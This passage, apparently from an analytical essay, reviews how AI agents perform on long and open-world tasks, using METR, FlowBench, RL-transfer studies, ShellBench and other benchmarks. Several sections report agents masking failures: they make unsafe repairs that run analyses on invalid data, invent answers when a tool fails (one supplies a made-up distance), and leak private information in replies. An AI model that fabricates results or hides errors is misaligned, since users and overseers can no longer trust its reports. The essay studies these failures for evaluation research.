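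METR's results lie between these extremes. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin toss, it would have succeeded in all six on fewer than 2% of the tasks. Zhao cites a similar pattern across METR's data. All of an agent's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

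Failures can be spread across many questions even when the questions are very easy. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent answers across repeated tries and variants, the average fell to 86%, and scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%.

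Those five models got at least one right answer in every family. If each answer has a 97% chance of being right, four independent answers will all be right about 89% of the time, which is close to the 86% the models achieved. So most of the drop is what p^n gives for a small error rate. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text.

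The exam overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general, because its designers built each family from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four tries. It also tests single answers without tools, so it does not directly measure how well an agent notices and corrects a slip during a job.

### Joining skills

Some long jobs are short jobs repeated. METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could share them out and finish in an hour. Its typical long task is closer to debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. An agent doing such a job has to use what it learned in earlier steps as well as perform each new one.

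Researchers have long studied a simple form of this called compositional generalisation, which means combining familiar parts in new ways. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". They argued that there was no reason to expect this of the neural networks of the time.

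Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested this in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). They trained networks to turn commands such as "walk twice and look left" into sequences of actions. When the training examples were a random sample of all the commands, the networks carried out the remaining ones almost perfectly. But when training included "jump" only on its own, alongside combinations of other verbs, the best network got only about 1% of the new commands with "jump" right, whereas a person who learns the word can immediately follow a command to jump twice.

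Later work overcame that failure. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Denny Zhou and colleagues gave an existing language model 14 examples and prompted it to break each command into smaller ones. It solved at least 99% of the commands, including ones longer than its examples. With a more usual prompt to reason step by step, it solved 16%. The model had the abilities it needed, but whether it combined them depended on the prompt.

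The same difficulty arises in interpreting an agent's score. *Compositional Underdetermination in AI Agents* (2026) argues that success on a task combining several skills can have very different explanations. An agent that books a trip within a budget may know how to apply a spending limit to any purchase, or it may have learned a routine that works only for trips. Its score on trips would be the same either way, but only the general skill would carry over to ordering catering within a budget. The paper therefore recommends that benchmarks report success rates together with diagnostic evidence of how an agent plans, uses tools, retrieves information, keeps track of the situation and combines safety rules.

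This argument doesn't show that agents lack reusable skills. An agent that stays within budget on 50 unfamiliar kinds of purchase is unlikely to have a separate routine for each, so behaviour alone can make a reusable skill the much more plausible explanation. In practice, it is hard to know which combinations are unfamiliar to a model whose training data covers much of the internet.

### FlowBench

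FlowBench, a benchmark for bioinformatics (the computer analysis of biological data), shows how much a combined score can hide. In *Can AI agents actually do bioinformatics?*, its developers, Kurjan and Cribbs, scored three parts of the work separately for 23 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

The first part is planning an analysis. Most models, including the cheapest, scored at or near 100% when the request named the software tools to use. When it gave only the biological goal and the data, every model scored between 44% and 57%, even though the most expensive cost about 792 times as much as the cheapest. Naming the tools turns much of an open problem into a closed one, and the models' success on the closed version did not predict their success on the open version well.

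Kurjan and Cribbs conclude that bigger models are unlikely to close this gap, but their evidence is limited. A plan passed only if it matched a combination of tools they had approved in advance, so a sound but unlisted combination would have failed. All the models failed on the same block of requests, which could be because they share a weakness or because the list was too narrow. The models they name, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 Pro, are also older than current models.

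For the second part, the developers broke the analysis, for example by supplying an empty file, and watched what the agent did. Some faults could not be fixed, so the right response was to stop and report them. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 75% of these cases and never attempted an unsafe repair. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made unsafe repairs in 50% of cases, which let the analysis run to the end on invalid data. This kind of recovery has the opposite effect to the one in the opening calculation, because it hides an error from every later step.

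The third part is interpreting the results of a finished analysis. The models got about 74% to 80% of multiple-choice questions right, and they all declined to answer questions that the evidence couldn't settle. But some of them had tried to repair files that couldn't be repaired, so knowing when to decline a question seems to be a separate skill from knowing when to give up on a task.

If success at planning and interpretation were independent, an agent that chose suitable tools half the time and interpreted 77% of results correctly would do both about 39% of the time. If the request named the tools, that rate would rise to about 77%. Someone who saw only the average across both kinds of request could not tell which kind the agent could handle.

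Kurjan and Cribbs also changed the scaffold while keeping the model the same. Plans were complete only when the scaffold required the model to state which steps depended on which. Adding this requirement and a single check for missing steps raised completeness to 100%. Asking the model to try again after an automatic validator found a fault lowered completeness by 23.7 percentage points. How well a model joins steps therefore depends partly on the scaffold.

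### Amdahl's law

An agent that does most of a job very quickly may still shorten the whole by less than people expect. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, made this argument in 1967 about computers with several processors. If a fraction f of a job becomes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

If an agent speeds up 90% of a job a hundredfold, the whole job becomes 1 / (0.1 + 0.009), or about 9.2, times faster. Even an infinitely fast agent could speed up the job only tenfold, because the remaining 10% would take as long as before.

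For a 40-hour job, this means the agent does 36 hours' work in about 22 minutes and a person spends four hours on the rest. If the person also needs two hours to check the agent's work, the total rises to about 6.4 hours and the speed-up falls to 6.3. Failures can reduce the speed-up even more. Without the two-hour check, if the agent fails 20% of the time and the person, on discovering this, does all 36 hours' work by hand, the average job takes about 11.6 hours and the speed-up is only 3.5. An agent that never failed but did its part only ten times faster than a person would give a speed-up of 5.3.

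Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson replied that people with faster computers tend to take on bigger problems. A scientist whose agent does the data analysis a hundred times faster may run 50 analyses instead of one, and get much more from the same working week. But someone still has to interpret those 50 analyses, and if interpreting each one takes as long as before, that work soon takes up most of the week.

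## Whether skill trained in closed environments transfers

Whether an agent learns reusable skills or routines that each work on only one kind of job depends partly on its training. Besides training models on text, many developers now use reinforcement learning, in which an agent practises in simulated environments such as a mock online shop. One round of practice usually goes like this:

1. The agent attempts the same task several times, often eight.
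2. A checker scores each finished attempt, for example 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. An algorithm adjusts the model so that the actions in better-than-average attempts become more likely and the actions in the others become less likely.

GRPO, a common training algorithm, weights each attempt by its score minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, no attempt is better than average and the agent learns nothing from the task. Every action in a successful attempt gets the same weight, whether or not it helped. Training therefore strengthens any behavior that tends to accompany high scores in that environment, including habits that would be useless or harmful elsewhere.

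A skill learned in a closed environment can transfer to new tasks in the same environment, to new environments, or to live use with real websites, customers and colleagues. The distribution shift, or the difference between the situations an agent trained on and those it later meets, usually grows in that order.

### Training in one environment

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, measured transfer to new tasks and new environments. They trained two small open models, the 3-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The five environments were WebShop (an online shop), SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (making items as in Minecraft), ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) and BabyAI (moving around a grid).

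Skill transferred well to new tasks in the same environment. The group split each environment's tasks into easy and hard ones by how well the larger model did on them before training. After training on only the easy shopping tasks, that model scored 77.5 out of 100 on the hard ones, up from 17.4.

Transfer to new environments was much weaker. The table gives the larger model's scores, with the environment it trained in shown in bold.

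| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** |

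On average, the larger model gained 41 points in the environment it trained in (held-in) and 3.4 points in the others (held-out). The smaller model gained 51 and 3.3. Fifteen of the larger model's 20 held-out scores rose, so training in one environment usually helped a little elsewhere. The largest held-out gain was 18.5 points on WebShop after training on SearchQA, plausibly because the original model tended to paste the whole shopping request into the search bar, while the trained one had learned to pick out the details worth searching for.

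The worst result came after training in BabyAI, when the larger model's WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues concluded that the agent had come to depend on this list, which WebShop doesn't provide. But the same training nearly doubled the smaller model's WebShop score, from 15.3 to 28.4. If dependence on the list caused the larger model's fall, it is unclear why the smaller model improved. Chance differences between training runs may also have contributed.

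Training in several environments worked better. After WebShop, the larger model was trained in TextCraft, where it reached 82.5, while its WebShop score barely changed (from 86.5 to 86.3). A model trained in all five environments in sequence did about as well as one trained on a mixture of them. A developer can therefore add environments without losing much of what the agent learned before. This is wider coverage, not transfer, but the difference may not matter to someone whose work resembles one of the training environments.

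### Which environments preserve other skills

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, got less favourable results with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. They trained it in WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld (laboratory tasks) or Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), and tested it in the other three. The model almost never succeeded in SciWorld at first, so reinforcement learning had few successes to reward. For their main comparison, they therefore first trained it to imitate sample runs from three of the environments.

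Reinforcement learning then raised the success rate in the training environment by 20 to 61 percentage points. All 12 success rates in other environments fell, by about four points on average. Xi and colleagues found mostly small gains in other environments, but they used different models and a different set-up, so the reason for the difference is unclear. In both studies, nearly all the improvement was in the environment where the model had trained.

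Training in SciWorld lowered success in other environments by 2.2 points on average, Sokoban by 3.7, WebShop by 4.7 and ALFWorld by 6.7. Sokoban is an abstract puzzle and ALFWorld imitates a household, so realism doesn't explain the order. Liu and colleagues suggest that training does less damage when the agent has to read more at each step and when the tasks need more planning. ALFWorld's descriptions averaged 1,572 characters, and those of the other three between 2,851 and 3,114. They estimated planning from the number of steps a task took, counting every failure as 50. WebShop averaged 34 steps and the others between 42 and 44. Four environments are too few to establish two causes, as the group more or less concedes.

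They therefore tested directly whether the amount of reading mattered. In about half of the training runs, they added irrelevant text to what the agent saw, such as a household monitor displaying a shop page. For the model trained in WebShop, this raised average success in the other environments from 13.3% to 17.7%. The improvement was much smaller after training in ALFWorld or Sokoban. The WebShop model had scored 18.0% before any of this training, so the extra text prevented most of the loss but gave the agent no new general skill.

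### OpenAgent

A new environment changes many things at once. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) changed them separately in a test called OpenAgent. Their agents, based on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, answered questions about places in Beijing using 12 simulated tools. To find where a phone number belongs, for example, an agent uses one tool to turn the number into a name and then another to turn the name into coordinates. One agent learned by reinforcement learning and another by imitating correct runs. After training, the researchers altered the user's query, the tools, the observations (what the tools return) or the whole domain.

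| What changed | How | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Accuracy after imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 91.4% | 82.3% |
| Query | Irrelevant chat surrounds the request | 61.0% | 75.2% |
| Tools | A random code replaces a tool's name | 86.0% | 65.2% |
| Tools | The order in which tools depend on each other is reversed | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Observations | Results arrive in a different format | 90.5% | 82.2% |
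| Observations | A tool returns nothing, but another could do the job | 62.5% | 55.2% |
| Observations | An error message names a replacement tool | 89.1% | 57.3% |
| Domain | Medical services replace places in Beijing | 87.8% | 59.2% |

The figures for random codes, empty results and replacement tools are averages over three tools that the group altered one at a time.

The agent trained by reinforcement learning kept 96% of its accuracy when the whole domain changed to medicine. However, each medical tool corresponded to one of the original tools and linked to the others in the same way, so only the vocabulary was new. The agent lost more than half its accuracy when the subject stayed the same but the order of the tools was reversed, for example so that a tool gave the phone number for a name instead of the name for a phone number. How similar a job looks to the training tasks may therefore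 be a poor guide to how well the agent's skill will carry over.

Training still helped when the order was reversed. The original model scored 29.3% in the unchanged setting and 20.2% with the order reversed, so 43.6% is a large improvement. Reinforcement learning was not always the more robust method. Irrelevant chat in the query lowered accuracy by 30 points for the agent trained with reinforcement learning and by seven points for the agent trained by imitation.

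Both agents did badly when a necessary tool failed and no other could replace it. The imitating agent invented an answer, and the other agent often acknowledged the failure but then invented one anyway. In one case it noted that the distance tool was unavailable and supplied a distance of 10,000 metres "for the sake of this exercise".

The training questions all had answers, so the agents had never practised giving up. After Lv and colleagues added disturbed runs to the imitating agent's training, including some with fatal errors, it declined unanswerable questions 99.6% of the time, up from 0.2%. The weakness was easy to fix once somebody had identified it, but in open-world work it is difficult to identify such weaknesses beforehand.

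The group also repeated some of the tests with a real driving-distance service instead of the simulated tool, retraining both agents on the service's results, and found the same pattern. The failures are therefore less likely to have come from the simulation, although testing with one real service is still very different from live use.

### High scores without much observation

An environment may also require less skill than its tasks suggest. In ALFWorld, an agent might have to find a bowl, clean it and put it in a cabinet. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, wrote a simple script that solved all 134 test games, while the expert program supplied with the benchmark solved 90.3%. The script visits containers and surfaces in an order based on where such objects usually were in the training games. At each stop it checks only whether the object is there,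 and once it has the object it follows a fixed recipe. This is much less than the task seems to require, which is looking around, noticing the bowl and keeping track of what each action did.

Trained agents often don't have to check the scene description for an object, because they also receive a list of permitted actions. Taking a bowl from a particular cabinet is on the list only if the bowl is there. Chen and Chen tested which source an agent relies on by altering the two separately and then together for a 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning. The model normally solved 91.8% of the games. It solved 74.6% with every description blank, 83.6% with misleading extra actions in the list, and 23.9% with both changes.

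Being able to use either source is a strength, but a score of 92% doesn't show that an agent reads the description at all. The agent also paid little attention to whether its actions had worked. When an action silently failed, it immediately repeated the action in only 13 of 403 cases. It often detected the failure later, so it still solved 87.3% of games in which 30% of its attempts to handle objects failed.

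These changes never occurred in training, so lack of practice may explain some of the failures, as Chen and Chen acknowledge. Still, an agent that has learned where bowls usually are in ALFWorld can make little use of that knowledge in a shop or a laboratory. This may help explain why training on ALFWorld harmed other skills the most in the comparison by Liu and colleagues.

Agents can also be asked directly what they have learned. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* with Task2Quiz, a test with 1,967 questions about 30 text-based game worlds containing rooms, containers and locked doors. Each agent first carried out tasks that took it through much of a world, then answered questions about it, such as where the apple was, how two rooms connected or which key opened a box.

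Task success was a poor predictor of how well an agent could describe its surroundings. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 completed the most tasks (68.8%) but had the lowest quiz score (50.2%) of the four models tested without special memory software. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, completed only 34.4% of the tasks but had the highest quiz score (58.6%).

The scoring may have inflated Qwen3-32B's result. If an agent never had the chance to learn a fact, the correct answer was that the question couldn't be answered, so an agent that explored little could score well by giving that answer. The test also doesn't show whether a good quiz score predicts success at new tasks in the same world, which would be more direct evidence of transfer. An agent can complete a familiar task without knowing how the world is laid out, but it will have more trouble if its usual route is blocked.

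### The common factor in benchmark scores

The training experiments so far used models with at most 8 billion parameters and a handful of environments. The evidence for transfer is stronger for frontier models, which developers train far more broadly. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. This single component accounts for about half the variance. It gives positive weights to benchmarks as different as science questions, software repair and games, so a model that does well on one of them tends to do well on the others.

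Epoch AI offers two explanations for why scores on different tasks rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all the tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. The scores would look much the same in either world, so the fact that they rise together doesn't show that training one ability improves the others.

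A second, much smaller component is slight evidence for the contingent explanation. Models that rank high on it are good at using computers as agents and comparatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all versions of Claude, which fits Anthropic's emphasis on agents that write code. If a single ability determined performance on every task, that work should have made Claude just as strong in mathematics. Epoch AI treats this as weak evidence because the component is only borderline significant. The models in the analysis are also older than today's.

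A more direct test is to put models in environments they haven't encountered before. ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of unfamiliar environments, called the result from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a step change. To the extent that the environments were new to the model, this is evidence of the transfer that the small models mostly lacked. ARC Prize also described the environments as bounded and deterministic, so an agent that works out a rule there can rely on it. In open-world work, a customer may respond differently to the same offer on a different day.

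### Learning during a long task

An agent may need less transfer from training if it can learn on the job. *EdgeBench* (2026), from Seed, the AI research group of the Chinese company ByteDance, tests whether agents can do so on 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, professional work, formal mathematics and games. The tasks take human experts 57 hours on average, and agents work on each for at least 12 hours. Agents can run unlimited tests of their own and submit work to a separate judge, which scores it against hidden criteria and returns feedback.

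A longer run could score higher simply because it includes more attempts, as in the pass@k calculation. The researchers tested this on 17 tasks with Claude Opus 4.8. One continuous 12-hour run scored 43.0 on average, while the best of six two-hour runs, each starting from scratch, scored 36.1. The agent therefore gained something from its earlier work that repeated sampling didn't provide.

For example, in one run an agent based on GPT-5.5 had to reconstruct a published analysis of gravitational waves from the detector data. Only 27 of its 224 submissions raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. But when feedback showed that the motion of the source was the weakest part of its analysis, the agent stopped changing the whole analysis and concentrated on that part. Its score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 over the run.

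Averaged over many tasks, the scores follow a smooth curve,

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β),

where t is the time spent, S_max is the highest score the agent is heading for, t_mid is the time it takes to get halfway there, and β sets how steeply the score rises. A curve fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the average score over the rest of the 12 hours with a typical error of less than one point. Individual runs are much less regular, with long plateaus and sudden jumps, so the curve can't tell a user when a particular job will be finished.

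Newer models also learn faster. On 18 tasks where the models' first attempts scored about the same, GPT-5.5 (released in April 2026) improved roughly eight times as much over two hours as GPT-5-Codex (released in September 2025). The researchers estimate from the leading models that learning speed doubles about every three months.

These results are strong evidence that agents can adapt to unfamiliar work. The professional tasks include rounds of criticism modelled on a client's reviews. But the agents could have their work judged repeatedly, with only a short wait between submissions. *EdgeBench* is therefore good evidence about long jobs with frequent, informative feedback, and weaker evidence about jobs where feedback is late, rare or misleading. It also doesn't test whether what an agent learns on one task helps it with the next.

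### Why the results differ

The poor transfer of small models is compatible with the broad improvement of large ones. A model trained only in BabyAI can do well by relying on BabyAI's list of actions. That habit would help little across a collection of environments that mostly lack such a list, so broad training should favour habits that work in many environments. A large model also starts with far more knowledge to apply. For both reasons, a 7-billion-parameter model's loss of 18 points on WebShop is weak evidence of how much a frontier model would lose.

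The more useful experiment would be to train two copies of a frontier model, one with all the developer's environments and the other with all except those involving, say, accounting, and then test both on accounting work. If the second copy did about as well as the first, its skill would have transferred, but if it did much worse, the first copy's success would be due mainly to having trained on accounting. Outsiders can't run this experiment. Epoch AI suggests that they instead find a benchmark of something unusual and check whether models' scores on it follow the common factor, although nobody outside the company can be sure what is unusual for a model.

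Even a close match would be incomplete evidence, because the common factor comes only from benchmark tasks, which are mostly easy to score and therefore easy to train on. The work that no benchmark covers probably includes a larger share of jobs where success is hard to define, and a correlation among scored tasks can't show how well a model would do those jobs.

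## Tests on everyday and professional work

Some newer benchmarks cover more of the work that is hard to score. Their tasks are based on requests people have sent to AI assistants or on projects professionals have completed.

### What an ordinary request leaves out

Suppose a manager tells an assistant to book somewhere for Thursday's team dinner and let everyone know. A colleague who knows the team can fill in what the message leaves out, but an agent has to find the missing details or guess.

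A manager who asks an agent to book a restaurant may not mention that one guest is vegan, or that the company won't pay more than £40 a head. An agent that books an excellent steakhouse has then followed the request, but the booking is useless. The agent has to suspect that a requirement is missing, then look for it in old emails or ask, because working harder on the stated goal won't reveal it.

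The files an agent works from may be out of date. If a folder contains last year's guest list and nothing marks it as old, an agent that takes the first suitable file will base its booking on the wrong information, however carefully it works. Checking the booking may not reveal the mistake, because the agent will check it against the same list.

Records may also conflict. The restaurant's website lists it as open, but according to an email, a private party has booked the whole restaurant that evening. An agent that checks only the website misses the conflict. If it finds both records, it has to decide which to rely on, and the newer one isn't always right.

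A coding agent can often run tests until they pass, but an agent arranging a dinner has no equivalent way to check that it has finished. It may stop after booking a table, without telling the guests, or carry on and do things nobody wanted.

According to *RealClawBench* (2026), a benchmark built from developers' real sessions with agents, earlier tests can remove what users leave implicit, the state of their files and the natural signs of success. A benchmark can be very hard without including any of these.

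### ShellBench

In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 100 everyday requests. They grouped about 10.5 million real requests to personal assistants by similarity and had a language model describe a typical scenario for each of the largest groups. Developers then turned scenarios into tasks, each with a simulated workspace of emails, spreadsheets, receipts, chat logs and other files. Some files are outdated or contradict one another, and a few workspaces include phishing emails. The median task has a 43-word request and 188 files.

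Code checks the results of ten tasks. For the other 90, a language model judges the results against a list of yes-or-no criteria, typically seven or eight per task. The agent passes a task only if it meets all of them.

In one task, which resembles the team dinner, the agent has to recommend a restaurant that everyone can reach, afford and eat at. A saved listing shows one restaurant as open, but an email confirms that somebody has hired it for the evening. Another has a table, but at a more distant branch with the same name. Agents chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 runs, but only 220 runs (26%) passed. The answer also had to name the files that settled the budget and timing, and 518 runs failed for that reason alone. Without this requirement, 87% would have passed.

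How much this failure matters depends on the user. Someone who just wants dinner would be happy with most of those 518 answers, but an auditor who has to show where each figure came from would not. In *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, Rubio-Licht (2026) reports that 51% of failures in the first round of results involved leaving something out, and that in 87% of those cases the agent had already collected the missing information. So in about 44% of all failures, the agent found what it needed but didn't put it in the answer, which is more a problem of keeping track of requirements than of finding facts.

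*Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) describes the first release, which covered 12 models and 53,100 runs. The December version covers 19 models and 84,600 runs, and the same three models lead. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of its runs, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4%. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 58.8% across three levels of reasoning, but at the highest level it passed 66.4%, more than any other model.

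When each task was run three times, GPT-6 Astra's failures were concentrated in certain tasks. If each run had an independent 62.5% chance of passing, the model would pass all three attempts at a task 24% of the time and at least one attempt 95% of the time. The actual figures were 48.8% and 75.1%. The model failed all three attempts at about a quarter of the tasks, and further retries would probably not have solved many of them.

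Of the runs that met every correctness criterion, 11.2% broke a safety criterion, for example by including private information in an email reply. Koc and colleagues point out that the safety criteria don't measure how serious the harm would be.

The 62.5% pass rate depends on how the tasks were selected and scored, so it doesn't mean that agents fail more than a third of everyday requests. When reviewers selected the tasks, they considered difficulty, which they judged partly from trial runs by two of the models in the study. Easier tasks would have given higher scores. A run that meets seven of eight criteria counts as a failure, just like one that meets none.

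The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, is also one of the leading models being tested, and it makes errors. People checked a sample of 278 of its verdicts on individual criteria and agreed with 94% of the passes and 80% of the fails. If the errors were independent, people would agree with all the passes in only about 61% of runs that passed eight criteria (0.94^8). But the judge also fails some sound work, and its errors may cluster in a few disputed criteria. Nobody graded whole runs by hand, so it is unclear whether the true pass rates are higher or lower than the reported ones.

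### Agents' Last Exam

Professional projects are usually longer than these errands and need specialised knowledge and software. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) created the benchmark Agents' Last Exam by asking more than 250 experts for projects they had already completed, often over days or weeks. It has 1,490 tasks from 55 fields. Only 150 of the tasks are public, to keep the rest out of training data. For each task, an agent gets a written description, a virtual computer with the necessary software, and up to five hours.

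Scoring is almost entirely automatic. In one manufacturing task, the agent plans the path of a cutting tool. If the tool would collide with something, the score is zero. Otherwise a program compares the surface of the resulting part with an expert's version:

score = 0.70 × (share of the surface within 0.3 mm) + 0.30 × (share within 2.0 mm).

A part with 80% of its surface within 0.3 mm and all of it within 2.0 mm scores 0.86 but doesn't pass, because passing requires full credit.

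This explains a large gap in the results. The best combination in the original study, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, had an average score of 64.7% on the easiest of three groups of tasks but passed only 38.1% of them. It passed 24.0% of all tasks and none in the hardest group, where no combination passed more than one of the 38 tasks. But the tasks seem to have been grouped by how well agents had done on them, so the near-zero results in the hardest group may be partly due to selection.

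Newer models do much better. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* gives scores on a revised set of 122 public tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9%, Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi 3.1 Pro each passed 43.4%, and GPT-6 Astra passed 42.6%. With so few tasks, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, so these scores don't reliably rank the top models. Some of the rise from 24.0% may have come from the changes to the tasks. But GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, passed only 30.3% of the revised tasks in the same scaffold as GPT-6 Astra, so much of the rise probably came from better models. Gemini 4 Carbon's average score was 77.4%, so agents now complete a large part of many projects that they don't finish to the required standard.

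The failures may come more from missing expertise than from bad execution. Sun and colleagues had language models sort the failures of Claude Opus 4.7, and about three quarters fell under lack of knowledge, invention of facts or a poor choice of method. But they instructed the models to record a gap in knowledge whenever a domain expert would have avoided the mistake, which favored that result because an expert would avoid most mistakes.

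### How scoring closes professional work

The designers had to turn much of professional work into closed tasks so that they could score it automatically. Sun and colleagues, for example, would reject the task "Design an RPG game with monsters" because there is no objective way to tell a good game from a bad one. They would accept a task to reproduce an existing game with particular software, because a program can compare the copy with the original. Reproducing a game may take as long as designing one, but it doesn't require deciding what would be fun to play.

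Mercor (2026) made a similar change to its benchmark of banking, consulting and legal work. Experts audited the tasks to make sure each had a single correct, well-specified answer, and the company added missing information to the files. This makes the scores fairer, since agents don't lose points for failing to guess what a question means. It also removes part of the job, because consultants often have to work out what a client is asking.

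Some tests leave more for the agent to discover. *DAYJOB*, from Surge AI, which sells data for training and testing AI, includes 50 tax assignments spread over 1,789 files. Agents have to prepare the work and spot issues the client may have overlooked. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reached the passing score of 95% on 10.8% of attempts. The overlooked issues, the difficulty of tax law or the strict threshold might explain the low pass rate, but the rate alone isn't enough to tell how much each contributed.

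Models that do well on one of these tests don't necessarily lead on another, as the following pass rates show. The ShellBench figures are for each model's highest reasoning setting.

| Model | ShellBench | Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | DAYJOB: Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.3% | 42.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52.9% | 43.4% | 9.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 48.9% | Not listed | 10.8% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 42.7% | 38.5% | 6.0% |

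GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 11 points on everyday tasks but has no lead on the professional ones, and the tax test roughly reverses the order of the first three models. With 50 tax assignments, differences of a few points could be chance. Still, a firm choosing an agent for tax work would learn little from the ShellBench column.

Agents can also score low on professional software for reasons unrelated to unclear requests. *Running the Gauntlet* (Vysotskyi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduced GauntletBench, a set of 100 tasks in five less familiar kinds of application, including a video editor, a 3D modeller and a circuit designer. The tasks require seeing what is on the screen, following changes over time and reasoning about three-dimensional shapes. An automated system scores them. The best agent completed 19.1% of the tasks, while people without expert training completed over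 80%.

GauntletBench is thus mainly evidence about perception and unfamiliar tools, and the high human score suggests that the tasks are clear enough. The result dates from June 2026, and no scores for newer models seem to have appeared. Most wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam also came from errors in visual perception. Agents can sometimes avoid this weakness by writing commands and scripts, as they mostly did in Agents' Last Exam, although 34% of its public tasks name graphical software as the main tool. That helps when a script can produce the same file, but not when the task is to judge whether a video looks right.

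### Code that works but isn't ready to use

Work that passes automatic tests may still be unusable. METR tested this in 2025 on 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The projects' own programmers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR gave the same tasks to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and checked its solutions with the programmers' tests, which the agent never saw. METR then reviewed 15 of the solutions by hand to judge whether the project could accept them without substantial further work.

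The agent passed the tests in 38% of runs, but none of the 15 solutions was ready to use, and each had at least three kinds of problem. Of the four that passed the tests, all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three broke the project's formatting rules. One also had a fault in its main function that the programmers' tests had missed.

The agent could have learned these requirements from the rest of the project, where thousands of files show how the programmers document and test their code. These are typical unstated requirements, because experienced contributors meet them without being told and the tests don't check them.

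None of the four working solutions was ready to use, but with so small a sample, the true share of usable solutions could still be as high as about half. Both projects have unusually strict standards, and a person writing a small program for private use might have accepted all four. METR also used a basic scaffold.

A solution that isn't ready to use may still save a programmer a good deal of time. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a solution that passed the tests, about a third of the time the original work took. But METR took the tasks from a randomised trial in which experienced programmers had worked more slowly when they used AI tools. The estimates were rough and may leave out some of the time people spend instructing an agent and understanding its code.

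Later work suggests that the gap persisted in models released after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In their 2026 essay on open-world evaluations, Kapoor and colleagues report that the maintainers who decide what goes into a project don't accept most solutions that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark. They also describe two much larger projects. Agents based on GPT-5.2 wrote a web browser with over a million lines of code in a week. It could display simple websites but was far from ready for release. Claude agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, for about $20,000. It could compile the Linux operating system, though critics judged it worse than what a good compiler engineer would produce.

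These projects are far beyond anything Claude 3.7 Sonnet could have done, so the agents' ability to produce working code has grown greatly. It is less clear whether the unmeasured qualities have improved as much, but METR's 2025 study of time horizons gives some evidence. METR scored each task's messiness from 0 to 16, with one point for each property such as a changing environment, irreversible mistakes or a scoring rule that the instructions don't state. Agents succeeded less often on messier tasks than on cleaner tasks of the same length. However, they improved at a similar rate on both, and METR found no sign that progress on the messier tasks had levelled off.

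METR's finding that success rose at similar rates on messy and clean tasks is one of the better arguments for expecting success on closed tasks to carry over with a delay. If success on messy work rises at the same rate from a lower starting point, agents will reach any given level later than they did on clean work. But none of METR's tasks scored above 8 out of 16 for messiness, so the similar rates may not hold for much messier work. The models in the study are also far behind current ones.

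### The iPhone app

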